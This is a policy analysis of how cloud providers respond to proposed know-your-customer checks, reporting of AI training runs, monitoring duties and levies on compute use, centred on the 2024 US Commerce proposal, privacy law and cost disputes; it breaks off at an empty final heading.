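# How and why cloud providers resist reporting, monitoring and levies on compute use

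## What governments ask of cloud providers, and why providers object

Cloud providers rent out computing power, storage and networks in their data centres. Their customers include individuals, small firms, government agencies and developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Training a single large AI model can take tens of thousands of specialised chips running for months, and building a data centre on that scale is expensive, so AI developers often rent. A fairly small number of companies therefore know who has enough chips to train a powerful AI system, and public authorities mostly do not. Since 2021 governments have proposed that these companies identify their customers, report large training runs, disclose their data centres' energy use, or pay a levy on their sales. The companies have welcomed some of these proposals and resisted others.

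"Compute" is the computing power that AI developers rent to train or run AI systems. Engineers measure it in total operations (FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication) or in chip-hours (one chip rented for one hour).

An intermediary is a firm that stands between the state and the people whose conduct the state wants to know about or control. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers should be intermediaries in the regulation of AI, much as airlines check passengers' identities and deny boarding, and banks keep records and act against illicit flows of money. Cloud providers already have some duties of this type, such as reporting child sexual abuse material.

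### How compute is rented, and from whom

Much of this trade takes the form of infrastructure as a service, or IaaS. The provider supplies processing, storage and networks, and the customer chooses what software to run on them. The basic machine is a server, which holds several AI chips alongside ordinary processors, memory and network links. Providers usually divide servers into isolated virtual machines so that many jobs can share the hardware. A customer with a very large training job takes whole servers, sometimes as "bare metal", meaning that the customer controls all the software while the provider controls the network. Customers pay on demand, by the second or the hour, or reserve capacity for days or months. Someone who pays for a finished chatbot, by contrast, never controls the chips.

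Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon Web Services (AWS) had 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each, and SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI earlier in the year, had 3%. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had 2%, as did CoreWeave, one of the "neoclouds" that specialise in renting out AI chips.

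These shares are based on revenue from more than AI. The total includes software platforms and privately hosted clouds as well as IaaS, and AI-specific services make up only about a third of it, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). A ranking by AI chips for rent could look different, and it would leave out the chips that Google or Meta run for their own products. A rule that bound only the three largest providers would still miss nearly two-fifths of the market by revenue, including the neoclouds, which are among the fastest-growing of the smaller providers.

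### Four duties

A know-your-customer (KYC) duty requires a provider to identify a customer before or while serving it. The provider collects a name, an address and a means of payment. Stricter versions also cover the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer. The leading example is the 2024 US proposal to identify foreign cloud customers. Unless the rule sets a minimum purchase, the provider must check every new account, however little computing the customer buys.

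A reporting duty requires a provider to send specified information to an authority, either regularly or when a specified event occurs. The event may be a training run that exceeds a training threshold, the amount of compute above which the duty applies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its initial threshold at 10^26 operations. A requirement to report a data centre's electricity use each year is also a reporting duty, but it covers the provider's own conduct and involves no information about particular customers.

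A monitoring duty requires the provider to watch customers' activity for specified signs, such as the pattern of network traffic that large-scale training produces. Drafters can create this duty unintentionally by requiring a provider to report every training run on its machines rather than only those it knows of, because the provider must then look for runs that customers haven't mentioned.

A levy is a tax or fee on the sale or use of a service. To calculate it, the provider needs to know how much it sold and perhaps where the buyer is, but not what the buyer did with the chips. The dispute over a levy is therefore mostly about price and competition, and less about privacy.

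### The four roles in Heim and colleagues' scheme

Heim and colleagues start from a different question, namely what a provider is able to do for a regulator. They answer with four roles.

As a securer, the provider protects its customers' models and data with security guards, firewalls and access controls. Providers already do this because customers demand it. Heim and colleagues judge that current defences are adequate against opportunistic attackers if the customer also takes precautions, but inadequate against state-backed hackers.

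As a record keeper, the provider stores information on who used how much compute and when. This takes no active analysis. An authority may ask for the records after an incident, or the law may require the provider to send some of them without being asked.

A verifier also checks that a customer is who it claims to be, that a job declared as many small training runs is not one large run, and that a developer who passed a threshold notified the government. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky activities and continuous monitoring for riskier ones.

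A provider acting as an enforcer restricts or cuts off customers that break the rules. Providers can easily close an account, and they already do so under their own terms of service. To block one model and leave the rest of the account alone, they currently have to look at the customer's code or data.

The argument for regulating through providers is that it is efficient. Each provider serves several AI developers, so the regulator deals with fewer parties, and order size identifies the few customers who matter. In this scheme, KYC falls under record keeping and verification, and monitoring falls under verification. The scheme includes no levy. Each successive role puts more strain on the provider's relationship with its customers, so one would expect more resistance to it. A securer provides a service the customer pays for, while an enforcer may have to turn the customer away.

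### What a provider can see

Providers have a customer's name, billing address, card details and internet address, some of which a determined customer can fake. They also have billing data on the type of hardware and the hours of use, which a customer can hardly falsify. Many measure power consumption, traffic between servers and how hard the chips are working, because they need those readings to keep the machines working properly. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that they often collected such measurements already. Providers by design cannot normally inspect the customer's code, training data or model.

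A worked example shows how a large training run would appear in billing records. Suppose a run takes 10^26 operations and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The run would need 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. On 20,000 chips, it would last about 3,470 hours, or 145 days.

| Quantity | Value in the example | How the provider knows it |
|---|---|---|
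| Type and number of chips | 20,000 of one model | From the invoice |
| Rental period | 145 days | From the invoice |
| Chip-hours | 69 million | From the invoice, if need be by multiplication |
| Useful operations per second per chip | 4 × 10^14 | By assumption, or from measurements on the chips |
| Total operations | 10^26 | By inference: chip-hours multiplied by useful speed |
| Number of separate jobs | One training run | By inference from traffic and power, or from the customer's declaration |
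| Training data and purpose of the model | Unknown | From the customer, or by inspecting its work |

The least reliable input is the useful speed. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, or about 130 million chip-hours. That implies roughly 2.1 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about half the speed in the table. At that speed, the same 69-million-hour invoice would represent about 5.4 × 10^25 operations, and the customer would owe no report.

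A provider can still use a customer's chip-hours to calculate the most computation the customer could have done. The H100's peak speed is about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, so reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations at that precision would take at least about 28 million chip-hours. Less precise 8-bit arithmetic doubles the peak speed and halves that minimum. A customer that has used far fewer chip-hours has not crossed the threshold on that provider's machines, but one that has used more may have crossed it or may have spent the hours on many small experiments or on running a finished model for the public.

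Distinguishing those cases requires the technical measurements. Large-scale training tends to keep many chips at a steady load, with heavy data traffic between them and little to the outside world. Researchers have trained software to recognise such patterns. On a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from a research cluster, it identified with 95% accuracy which of ten kinds of AI model was running. Heim and colleagues doubt that the result carries over to commercial clouds, because the researchers ran most of the test jobs themselves, on few types of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high when each mistake could get an innocent customer reported to a regulator. Customers can also disguise a job, though this usually makes it less efficient.

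Developers can also split a training run between providers so that neither sees a reportable total. Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models has generally needed about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold sits just above today's largest models, a developer would have to spread the next one over more than ten providers. But this makes splitting difficult only for runs far above the threshold. A run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations could stay under a threshold of 10^26 if it were split between two providers. To catch such a case, providers would have to share information about their customers, and antitrust law restricts such exchanges between competitors.

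Some facts cannot be measured from outside, such as whether a developer trained on biological data or ran a required safety test. Some newer chips offer "confidential computing", which keeps a customer's data encrypted or sealed off, even from the machine's operator, while the chip processes it. In principle, the same hardware could reliably certify that a certain test took place and disclose nothing else. Heim and colleagues reported in 2024 that nobody had yet fully validated these techniques in production.

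### The privacy argument

Much of the legal argument in the United States depends on the distinction between usage data and content. Lu (2025) makes the most developed civil-liberties case in *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, starting from the promises that providers make. AWS, Microsoft and Google sell encryption and confidential computing, customers can hold their own encryption keys, and Microsoft states that it builds no backdoors for governments. A monitoring duty that extended to training data would force the companies to break those promises and perhaps redesign their products.

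The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government but not by private parties. However, a provider that searches mainly to assist the government becomes its agent. Lu draws on cases about child abuse images, including United States v. Miller (2020). In that case, a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned customers' files, because the law required it to report such images but not to search for them. By the same reasoning, a duty to report known training runs leaves a provider a private party, but a duty to inspect customers' models, which providers have no evident business reason to do, could make it a government agent.

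The customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu argues that encryption creates one, much as a lock does for a briefcase. She relies on Carpenter v. United States (2018), in which the Supreme Court protected location records that telephone companies held. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption does not create one, likening it to writing in a foreign language. The courts have not settled the question for data in the cloud.

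Lu's First Amendment argument concerns the providers' own rights. The government may compel a business to disclose facts if they are uncontroversial and the burden is reasonable. Names, payment details and hours of use easily meet that standard. A judgement that a customer's model could assist malicious hacking may not, because it is an opinion and the provider often lacks the data to form it. Lu thinks an order to write decryption software would be even harder to defend, because courts have treated some computer code as speech. This is her most speculative claim. Courts distinguish expressive code from merely functional code, and the best-known case, over Apple's refusal in 2016 to unlock an attacker's phone for the FBI, ended without a ruling when investigators got in by other means.

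Lu largely accepts the counterargument that usage totals reveal little content. In Smith v. Maryland (1979), the Supreme Court declined to protect the telephone numbers a person dials, as opposed to the conversation, because the caller gives them to the telephone company in the ordinary course of business. Chip-hours and billing records are probably in the same class. Lu recommends that governments collect only this kind of data, but admits that the figures that are easiest to collect lawfully may not be the best indicators of danger.

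In 2023, Heim and Egan, who advocate KYC, submitted *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls. They wrote that controls based on usage need not involve a privacy trade-off, since providers already collect the data for billing. But a customer who gives a supplier information in order to pay a bill has not agreed to its transfer to a government, and European data-protection law restricts the reuse of personal data for new purposes. Heim and colleagues themselves warn that some detailed chip measurements could expose features of a customer's data. For an AI company, even the total amount of compute used may be sensitive, since a rival would want to know that a competitor had begun a 145-day run in March. A regulator can address this concern about leaks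 and commercial confidentiality by storing reports securely and restricting access to them, without giving up the reporting requirement.

### Why a provider might resist, and why it might not

Compliance costs money. Staff must check documents, follow up doubtful cases and answer the authority's questions, and a monitoring duty also requires software that engineers must revise as AI methods change. The cost depends heavily on scope. Checking the identities of the few dozen customers who could conceivably train a frontier model costs far less than checking everyone who rents a server.

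Providers may lose more money from customers leaving than they spend on compliance staff. A foreign company may prefer a provider that does not report to Washington, and it has some reason to be cautious. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to order access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Supporters of regulation also worry about customers leaving. Heim and Egan urge international coordination because unilateral US rules could push customers towards less regulated jurisdictions. There is no reliable estimate of how many would leave. Neither paper measures it, and Heim and colleagues call for research on the question.

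Providers also object that a duty to monitor customers could expose them to liability. A provider without that duty can truthfully say it did not know what a customer was doing, but one that must monitor may be liable for what it misses, and to customers it reports or disconnects by mistake. A safe harbour, a rule that protects a firm from liability if it takes specified steps, partly answers this objection. Trade secrets are another concern. Customers guard their training plans, and providers may not want competitors to learn how many chips they have or how heavily those chips are used.

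Providers may also fear that a modest duty will grow, and supporters of regulation have published plans for how it could. Heim and colleagues describe the 2023 executive order as groundwork and set out what could follow: know-your-customer (KYC) checks for domestic customers, then verification, then powers to halt training runs, possibly with licences for the providers themselves. A company that opposes the first step because of the later ones is therefore responding to published proposals, whether or not those later steps are desirable.

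Providers also have reasons to welcome a duty. Under clear rules, a company knows what it must do and can refuse a suspicious customer without fear of losing the business to a laxer competitor. Compliance can open markets. Heim and colleagues discuss a "club" in which countries would receive advanced chips only if they adopted oversight rules, and a provider inside such a club would benefit. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, publicly backed a KYC approach to AI compute in May 2023, before the executive order.

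A rule may also hurt a large company's smaller rivals more than it hurts the company itself. A compliance department that costs $20 million a year would take about 0.01% of revenue at AWS, where revenue is running at $184 billion a year, but 4% at a neocloud with sales of $500 million. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the danger that regulation will entrench the largest providers. A high threshold reduces that danger only in part, since several of the small newcomers exist to rent out AI chips in bulk. When a large provider supports a duty, outsiders can rarely tell whether it does so out of public spirit or because the duty would burden its rivals more.

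### When the provider is also an AI developer

An intermediary is useful to a regulator partly because its interests differ from those of the firms it watches, but the interests of cloud providers and AI developers often coincide. Google rents out compute and develops its own models. In 2024 Heim and colleagues pointed to the financial ties between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic, which the US Federal Trade Commission had begun to examine that January. Some AI developers also sell cloud infrastructure, and SpaceX and Anthropic are now among the ten largest sellers, according to market figures for 2026. Synergy's chief analyst, quoted by TelecomTV, describes AI developers and neoclouds as both partners and competitors of the big providers.

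Heim and colleagues argue that a cloud provider with financial ties to an AI developer has an unusually strong incentive to collude with it on false reports, because both profit when the developer's model advances quickly. A provider that owns part of a developer would lose money by suspending the developer's training run. The conflict of interest also harms unaffiliated customers. If the law requires Google or Microsoft to analyse a rival AI company's workloads, the rival has to trust that only compliance staff will see the analysis. Possible remedies include outside inspection, whistleblower protection and rules that separate the cloud business from the AI business. Heim and colleagues also insist that reporting rules must cover a provider's own use of its compute, so that it cannot avoid reporting by claiming that it is not its own customer.

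### Theories of intermediaries and of lobbying

Reinier Kraakman's 1986 article *Gatekeepers* defines a gatekeeper as a third party that can prevent misconduct by withholding its cooperation, as an accountant does by refusing to sign false accounts. The article argues that the law should impose this role only when ordinary penalties fail to deter serious misconduct, the market gives the gatekeeper too little reason to act on its own, the gatekeeper can reliably stop the wrongdoer even if the wrongdoer tries other gatekeepers, and the law can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost.

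Compute fits some of these conditions better than others. Few providers can host a very large training run, so developers have limited room to shop around, although they may be able to use foreign providers or their own data centres. Providers could plausibly detect the size of a run at reasonable cost, but are unlikely to be able to detect its purpose that way. The most contested condition is whether there is serious misconduct that other penalties fail to deter, because a large training run is lawful in itself and most of the harm that regulators fear has not happened yet.

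Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal offered a more general model in 2017, with three parties: a regulator, an intermediary and a target. The regulator relies on the intermediary for something it lacks, such as expertise or access. But the intermediary has its own aims, and it may side with the target or reshape the rule while applying it. On this view, we should expect a cloud provider to object and, once it accepts the role of intermediary, to influence the rule, for example by helping to define what counts as a training run.

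Mancur Olson observed in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have much at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little. James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits are concentrated or spread out. The costs of a duty to report compute fall on perhaps a dozen large companies, while the benefit, somewhat greater safety, is spread across everyone. Wilson expected such measures to pass mainly when a determined politician or campaigner takes them up, often after a scandal or disaster.

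The theory explains why providers submit more comments to a consultation than the general public does. It does not show that those comments are wrong, since companies would organise against a pointless rule as readily as against a good one. The theory also fits less well when costs are spread widely or benefits are concentrated. Providers can pass a levy on to millions of customers, giving each a small reason to dislike it, and a rule that burdens newcomers most may benefit a few incumbents.

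### Seven tactics

Companies that object to a duty use a fairly stable set of tactics, and banks, telephone carriers and internet providers used many of them before compute became an issue. Using these tactics does not prove bad faith, because a request for a narrower rule may improve the rule.

- Narrowing the scope: asking for a higher threshold, or for fewer services and customers under the rule.
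- Offering a voluntary substitute: proposing an industry code or standard in place of a legal duty.
- Securing confidentiality: agreeing to report on condition that the authority withholds the information from the public and from competitors.
- Delay: seeking more consultation, further study or a later starting date.
- Litigation: asking a court to strike down, suspend or reinterpret the duty.
- Shifting the cost: getting customers, taxpayers or another firm in the supply chain to pay for compliance.
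- Warning that business will move elsewhere: predicting that customers or investment will go to places without the duty.

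## The US proposal to identify foreign cloud customers and report AI training

The main US attempt to impose a KYC duty on cloud providers began as a measure against hackers. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American IaaS providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Foreign attackers rent servers in the United States so that their traffic looks domestic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes how they open accounts, use them and abandon them before anyone can investigate. Some buy through resellers abroad that may never ask who they are.

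Commerce asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21. Before Commerce acted on them, President Biden's Order 14110 of October 2023 called for providers to make their foreign resellers check identities too, and to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist malicious cyber activity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January 2024, combined both orders in one proposed rule.

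Order 13984 envisaged that providers would store foreign customers' national identification numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security had already dropped this because public feedback persuaded it that checking the numbers would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary. It also left the foreign subsidiaries of American providers out of the plan, as several commenters had asked. However, commenters generally supported identity checks on all prospective customers, and some opposed any exemptions.

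### What a provider would have had to do

Under the proposal, a provider would:

1. Ask every prospective customer for a name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses used to reach the account. It would ask the same about beneficial owners, defined as anyone who owns at least 25% of the customer or has substantial control over it.
2. Work out which customers and owners are foreign, and verify those identities well enough to form a reasonable belief about who they are. The provider could choose its own methods, with or without documents.
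3. Decide in advance what to do when verification fails, such as refusing the account, watching it more closely or closing it.
4. Keep the records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account.
5. Hold foreign resellers to the same standard, and drop within 30 days any that failed to meet it.
6. Update the programme every year, certify to Commerce that it complies, and state how often the provider could not verify a foreign customer.
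7. Report any transaction it knew of that could allow a foreign person to train a large AI model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity.

Commerce could also order providers to restrict or refuse accounts for particular foreign persons, or for customers in particular countries, if it found a pattern of abuse.

The proposal did not define which AI models' training providers would have to report. Commerce planned to specify the technical features that would make a model reportable, which might include a compute threshold, in later "interpretive rules". Commerce did define "knowledge" broadly. A provider would know of a training run if it was aware of a high probability that one was happening, or if it deliberately avoided finding out. A provider would therefore not have to search for training runs, but it could not protect itself by ignoring obvious signs.

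The proposal also covered far more than rented AI chips. It applied to free trials, proxy services (which relay a user's traffic) and content delivery networks (which store copies of web pages close to readers).

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud, hosting and domain-name companies, most of them small or medium-sized, asked Commerce to withdraw the proposal. BSA (2024), a software association with about 40 members including Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, asked for extensive changes. It objected in particular to criminal penalties of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, on top of civil fines of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction. Eleven associations, including the coalition, wrote a joint letter asking Commerce to rethink the customer checks and handle the AI reports separately.

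### The exemption for firms that deter abuse

A provider could seek an exemption from the identity checks by running an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program" and describing it in writing. The Secretary of Commerce would consult the defence, justice, homeland-security and intelligence chiefs before deciding whether the programme followed good security practice. An exempt provider would send annual updates, and Commerce could revoke the exemption at any time. The exemption would not cover reports on AI training.

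The reasoning is that a provider that monitors account behaviour may catch an attacker whose identity documents appear valid. Industry supported the idea but objected to the terms. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition pointed out that the proposal set no deadline for a decision, no grounds for revocation and no right of appeal. It also noted that a programme had to consider suspicious identity evidence as a warning sign, which a provider could do only if it collected such evidence.

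Those complaints are fair, and Commerce could have met them without weakening the rule. BSA went further and proposed that firms with recognised security certificates, such as those based on international ISO standards, should qualify without a formal application. But such a certificate mainly shows that a company protects its own systems, and is weaker evidence that the company notices when a customer is attacking someone else's.

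### Would criminals simply lie?

*Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) was the objectors' best authority. It came from the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, through which company executives advise the White House. The report concluded that requiring providers to verify foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse. Experts had told the committee that state-backed hackers, whom investigators worry about most, are also the best able to pass as Americans, using US telephone numbers, postal addresses and internet connections. They can also break into an honest customer's account. Several experts expected the rule to enlarge the market in stolen identities.

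The companies that would have had to comply were well represented on the subcommittee that wrote the report. Executives from Amazon and Broadcom chaired it. Of the 35 leaders and members listed in the report, nine worked for Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Oracle. Another came from Cloudflare, which runs a content delivery network, and another from the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that had filed comments with Commerce in 2021. The only two from government worked for the federal cybersecurity agency, and none came from a university or civil-liberties group. The full committee took up the draft on a conference call in September 2023 (NSTAC, 2023), and the vote was unanimous, according to *White House Advisory Committee Recommends Ways to Combat Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure* (Edwards, 2024).

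The committee's terms of reference also favoured the industry's position, because the White House had asked for recommendations that would maintain "a voluntary, private sector-driven operational model". NSTAC recommended that government and industry agree on best practices before Commerce imposed any duty to collect data, which would delay the duty and offer a voluntary substitute for it.

The finding could still be right, since the same companies deal with the abuse every day, but the weak evidence behind it is a bigger problem. NSTAC admitted that it had been shown no rigorous study of the policy options and that the scale of the abuse was poorly understood. Some of its government witnesses expected KYC to make threats easier to monitor, while at least one conceded that there were no data on whether it would be useful. The finding therefore rests on informed opinion. The Internet Infrastructure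 Coalition used the lack of data as an argument against the rule, but a lack of data doesn't show whether the rule would work.

The committee was also judging an earlier plan. Its finding concerned the collection of national identification numbers, which Commerce later dropped. It also complained that the plan was unclear about foreign resellers, which the 2024 proposal covered. Dropping the identification numbers made the rule less intrusive but easier to evade, and covering resellers closed a gap that attackers had been using.

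Other evidence supports the objection. Some financial-sector representatives, who had no cloud business to protect, told NSTAC that their own know-your-customer checks were of limited use. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a busy criminal market in stolen cloud credentials, often for dormant accounts. A check at sign-up would not stop a criminal from using stolen credentials for an account that an honest customer had already opened.

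Commerce could defend the rule as meant to help investigators as well as deter attackers. A customer who gives a false identity still leaves a payment, a telephone number and a list of internet addresses, and if all providers must keep the same minimum records, a subpoena will usually produce something. Some attackers are also careless or short of money, and forged papers take time and money to obtain.

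The objection is much weaker for AI training. The earlier example of 20,000 chips running for 145 days would cost about $139 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, and nobody could obtain that much capacity with a stolen password. A foreign developer could still rent through an American shell company. The questions about beneficial owners were aimed at such arrangements, but an owner willing to lie could defeat them too.

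### Checking everyone, and the power to require it

The proposal required providers to verify only foreign customers, but providers often can't tell which customers are foreign. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the rule would in practice force providers to verify everybody. The text supports this reading, because it exempted an account from the remaining requirements only if the provider verified that the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. NSTAC likewise found no quick and accurate way to separate foreign from domestic users, and warned that a rule aimed at foreigners would give attackers one more reason to pose as Americans. Commerce asked commenters whether the data it proposed to collect would be enough to distinguish foreign from domestic customers.

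The coalition's proposed changes would have made the rule almost useless. It suggested that a provider could treat a customer as American if the customer signed up from a US internet address, gave a US billing address or simply claimed to be American. An attacker can get a US internet address for a few dollars a month from a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another location. The coalition also wanted to exempt all products sold mainly to individuals and small businesses. This exemption would have covered many harmless customers, but also the cheap, short-lived servers that had prompted the 2021 order.

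Commerce could have avoided sorting customers by checking all of them, or all who bought more than a set amount of compute, but its legal authority made that difficult. The proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that a rental between an American company and an American customer falls outside IEEPA, so Commerce could not require providers to collect data on such customers. The government could reply that it cannot regulate foreign transactions without some way of finding them. No court has decided the point for cloud accounts, but Congress could settle it by passing a law.

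IEEPA also bars the government from regulating the exchange of information across borders, directly or indirectly. The coalition argued that checks on users of proxy services would violate this rule. The argument has some legal support, since a federal court relied partly on the rule in 2020 when it blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. It applies better to proxies than to rented chips, because carrying communications is the purpose of a proxy but not of a training cluster.

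The coalition's strongest legal objection was that the proposal did not define a reportable model. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, requires public comment before a binding rule takes effect. An agency may skip that step when it only interprets an existing rule, but a threshold that decides who must report or face prosecution adds to the law. Commerce could have fixed this by proposing a numerical threshold and inviting comments on it.

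Two trade bodies also read the rule's scope differently. BSA thought it excluded ready-made software and development platforms, and asked Commerce to say so explicitly. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition feared it could cover blogs and family photo storage. The coalition had some reason to worry, because the Motion Picture Association had already told Commerce that web hosting and domain registration fell within the definition. Film studios want to know who runs pirate websites, so some support for the rule came from people concerned mainly with piracy rather than hacking or AI.

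### Do providers know what their customers train?

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition told Commerce that providers have "no way of knowing" when customers use their servers to train an AI model. This is broadly true for small jobs but overstated for the largest ones. As the billing example showed, a provider can use an invoice to work out the maximum number of operations a customer could have performed. Heim and colleagues found that commercial providers often also measure power, traffic and chip use.

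But the proposal asked for much more than the size of a run. BSA objected that providers often did not have the required information or could not lawfully hand it over. The legal objection rests on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 statute that bars certain communications and computing companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process, unless an exception applies. More private information requires stricter legal process.

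| Information in the report | Would the provider have it? | Legal process required, according to BSA |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment, email, telephone and internet addresses | Usually | Subpoena |
| Estimated operations, start and end dates | Roughly, from bills and reservations | Court order, or a warrant if the information reveals the content of communications |
| Training practices | Only if the customer explains them | Court order or warrant, on the same test |
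| Cybersecurity practices, including any theft of the model | Only if the customer explains them | Court order or warrant, on the same test |

BSA's statutory argument is serious, because renting out storage and processing is close to the centre of what the Act covers, and the proposal called for routine reports without a subpoena or a judge's involvement. The argument applies less directly to the rest of the rule, because under the identity checks the provider would keep most of the customer records itself and could wait for a subpoena before disclosing them.

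The Act lets a provider disclose records if the customer consents, which offers one way around the conflict. Providers could have required consent in their contracts, although a customer might dispute whether it was real if every American provider demanded it. BSA instead proposed that a foreign customer report its own training run to the US government once it had access to a large, defined amount of compute, such as 10^26 operations. The provider would only check that the customer had reported.

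This alternative undermines the providers' claim of ignorance, because to know which customers owe a report, a provider must be able to estimate who has access to that much compute. BSA acknowledged that a compute threshold would catch some harmless uses and miss powerful smaller models, but it thought the threshold more objective than Commerce's definition. The coalition preferred to let providers rely on a customer's own statement about its model. That would cost almost nothing, but unless the provider compared the statement with the customer's cloud bill, it would fail in the most important case, when a developer has something to hide.

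### Would foreign customers leave?

Providers had warned since 2021 that foreign customers would move to competitors abroad. BSA added that cloud customers expect to start work within minutes, and that a provider that made them wait for an identity check would lose them to one that did not. BSA asked Commerce to let customers use the service during the check, which the proposal had left as an open question. But an attacker who needs a server only for an afternoon could be done before a check that finishes the next day.

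One company told NSTAC that a KYC duty in another country had hurt its business there because customers did not want to supply the extra information. Another witness said overseas customers had not complained about bank KYC, because banks elsewhere follow similar rules. No equivalent regime existed abroad for cloud services, so the comparison supports the providers' case. Witnesses also thought that Europeans might see the rule as a new form of American surveillance, and that the Chinese providers Alibaba and Huawei would gain in emerging markets.

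Neither NSTAC nor the trade bodies estimated how many customers would leave. The risk of losing customers is probably highest for ordinary hosting, where they can choose among many similar suppliers, and lowest for very large training runs, which few companies can accommodate. The exclusion of foreign subsidiaries may also have reduced the loss of business, because some customers could perhaps have moved their accounts to an American provider's subsidiary abroad. The company would then have kept the revenue even though the rule didn't cover the customer.

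If the proposal drove attackers away from American cloud providers, it would partly succeed. But once attackers use an uncooperative provider abroad, American companies can no longer spot them and the FBI can no longer serve a subpoena. Intelligence agencies, which work under different powers, might find them easier to watch there.

### What would a check cost?

Commerce estimated that identifying a customer, verifying the identity and recording the result would take an employee 20 minutes on average and cost $39. In response, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, a company that sells compliance software to banks, which found that a know-your-customer (KYC) review cost between $500 and $4,500, or 13 to 115 times as much. The two sides also disagreed about nearly every other input to the cost estimate.

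| Input | Bureau of Industry and Security | Internet Infrastructure Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | 25 to 1,837 | Over 17,000 in the census category it thought closest |
| Building the programme | About two weeks of a manager's time | At least a year of engineering and over $1 million, for a smaller company |
| New accounts to check, per company per year | 100 to 1,000 | Many orders of magnitude more |
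| Cost of one check | $39 | $500 to $4,500, from banks |

Judging by the survey's other figures, a bank review is probably a poor comparison for most cloud accounts. Nearly all the banks had between 500 and 3,000 full-time staff on KYC, and most carried out between 2,000 and 4,000 reviews a month. Even a bank with 500 staff and 4,000 reviews would complete only eight reviews per person per month, or one every 20 working hours or so. A simple personal account would not take that long, so the survey was probably counting mostly corporate clients, for whom a bank may have to trace chains of ownership and ask where the money comes from. The coalition also compared the 31 to 210 days that a bank review takes with Commerce's 20 minutes, but the first figure appears to measure how long the client waits and the second how long an employee works.

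The comparison is fairer for a foreign company with several layers of shareholders. The proposal would have required the provider to identify every owner of 25% or more, verify those who were foreign and keep the information up to date. Cloud providers rarely ask about owners, and no employee could do all this in 20 minutes. The true cost therefore depends on the mix of customers. It would be close to Commerce's figure for an individual with a passport and a bank card, and perhaps in the coalition's range for a complicated company.

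Commerce's number of accounts is harder to defend than its cost per check. Its high estimate for carrying out the checks, about $71.5 million a year, assumes that 1,837 companies each check 1,000 accounts at $38.94 per account. At the bank prices, the total would be between $0.9 billion and $8.3 billion. A large hosting company may open far more than 1,000 accounts a year. If it opened a million, it would spend $39 million even at Commerce's price, more than half of Commerce's estimate for the entire industry.

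Commerce's estimate for building the programme also looks too low, because it counted a manager's time but left out the software engineers who would have to redesign the sign-up process. The coalition's figure of $1 million comes from one unnamed member with an interest in a high number, but there would certainly be some engineering cost. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it lacked the data to put a precise value on the benefits. Its estimate of total compliance costs ranged from $270,672 to $171.7 million a year, which is too wide a range to show whether the rule was worth it.

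The cost figures support a narrower rule. A $39 check uses up nearly eight months of revenue from a customer who rents a small server at $5 a month. Even a $4,500 review adds about 0.003% to the bill for the $139 million training run. A KYC duty limited to customers who buy very large amounts of compute would cost little by either side's figures, but it would do nothing about the hackers the 2021 order addressed.

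### Microsoft's position

Microsoft had publicly favoured this narrower kind of duty for AI data centres since May 2023, when Brad Smith proposed one, eight months before Commerce published its rule. The company had also taken part in the earlier consultation on hacking in 2021, and according to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, it described its own methods of preventing abuse there.

The filing by BSA, to which Microsoft belongs, is consistent with both positions. BSA wrote that KYC can play an important role in AI policy if it focuses on the most capable models, and asked Commerce to separate that goal from the fight against hackers. An association's filing reflects what its members can agree on, so it is imperfect evidence of what any one of them wants. Still, a company can support checks on a few large AI customers and oppose them for millions of small accounts without contradicting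 itself.

The more telling difference is that BSA's version would have the customer report to the government, while the provider confirms that a notification exists. The provider would collect no details about the model and would avoid most of the liability for getting them wrong. Smith's public support for KYC did not commit Microsoft to the heavier role Commerce wanted for providers, which was to report on their customers themselves.

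### What became of the rule

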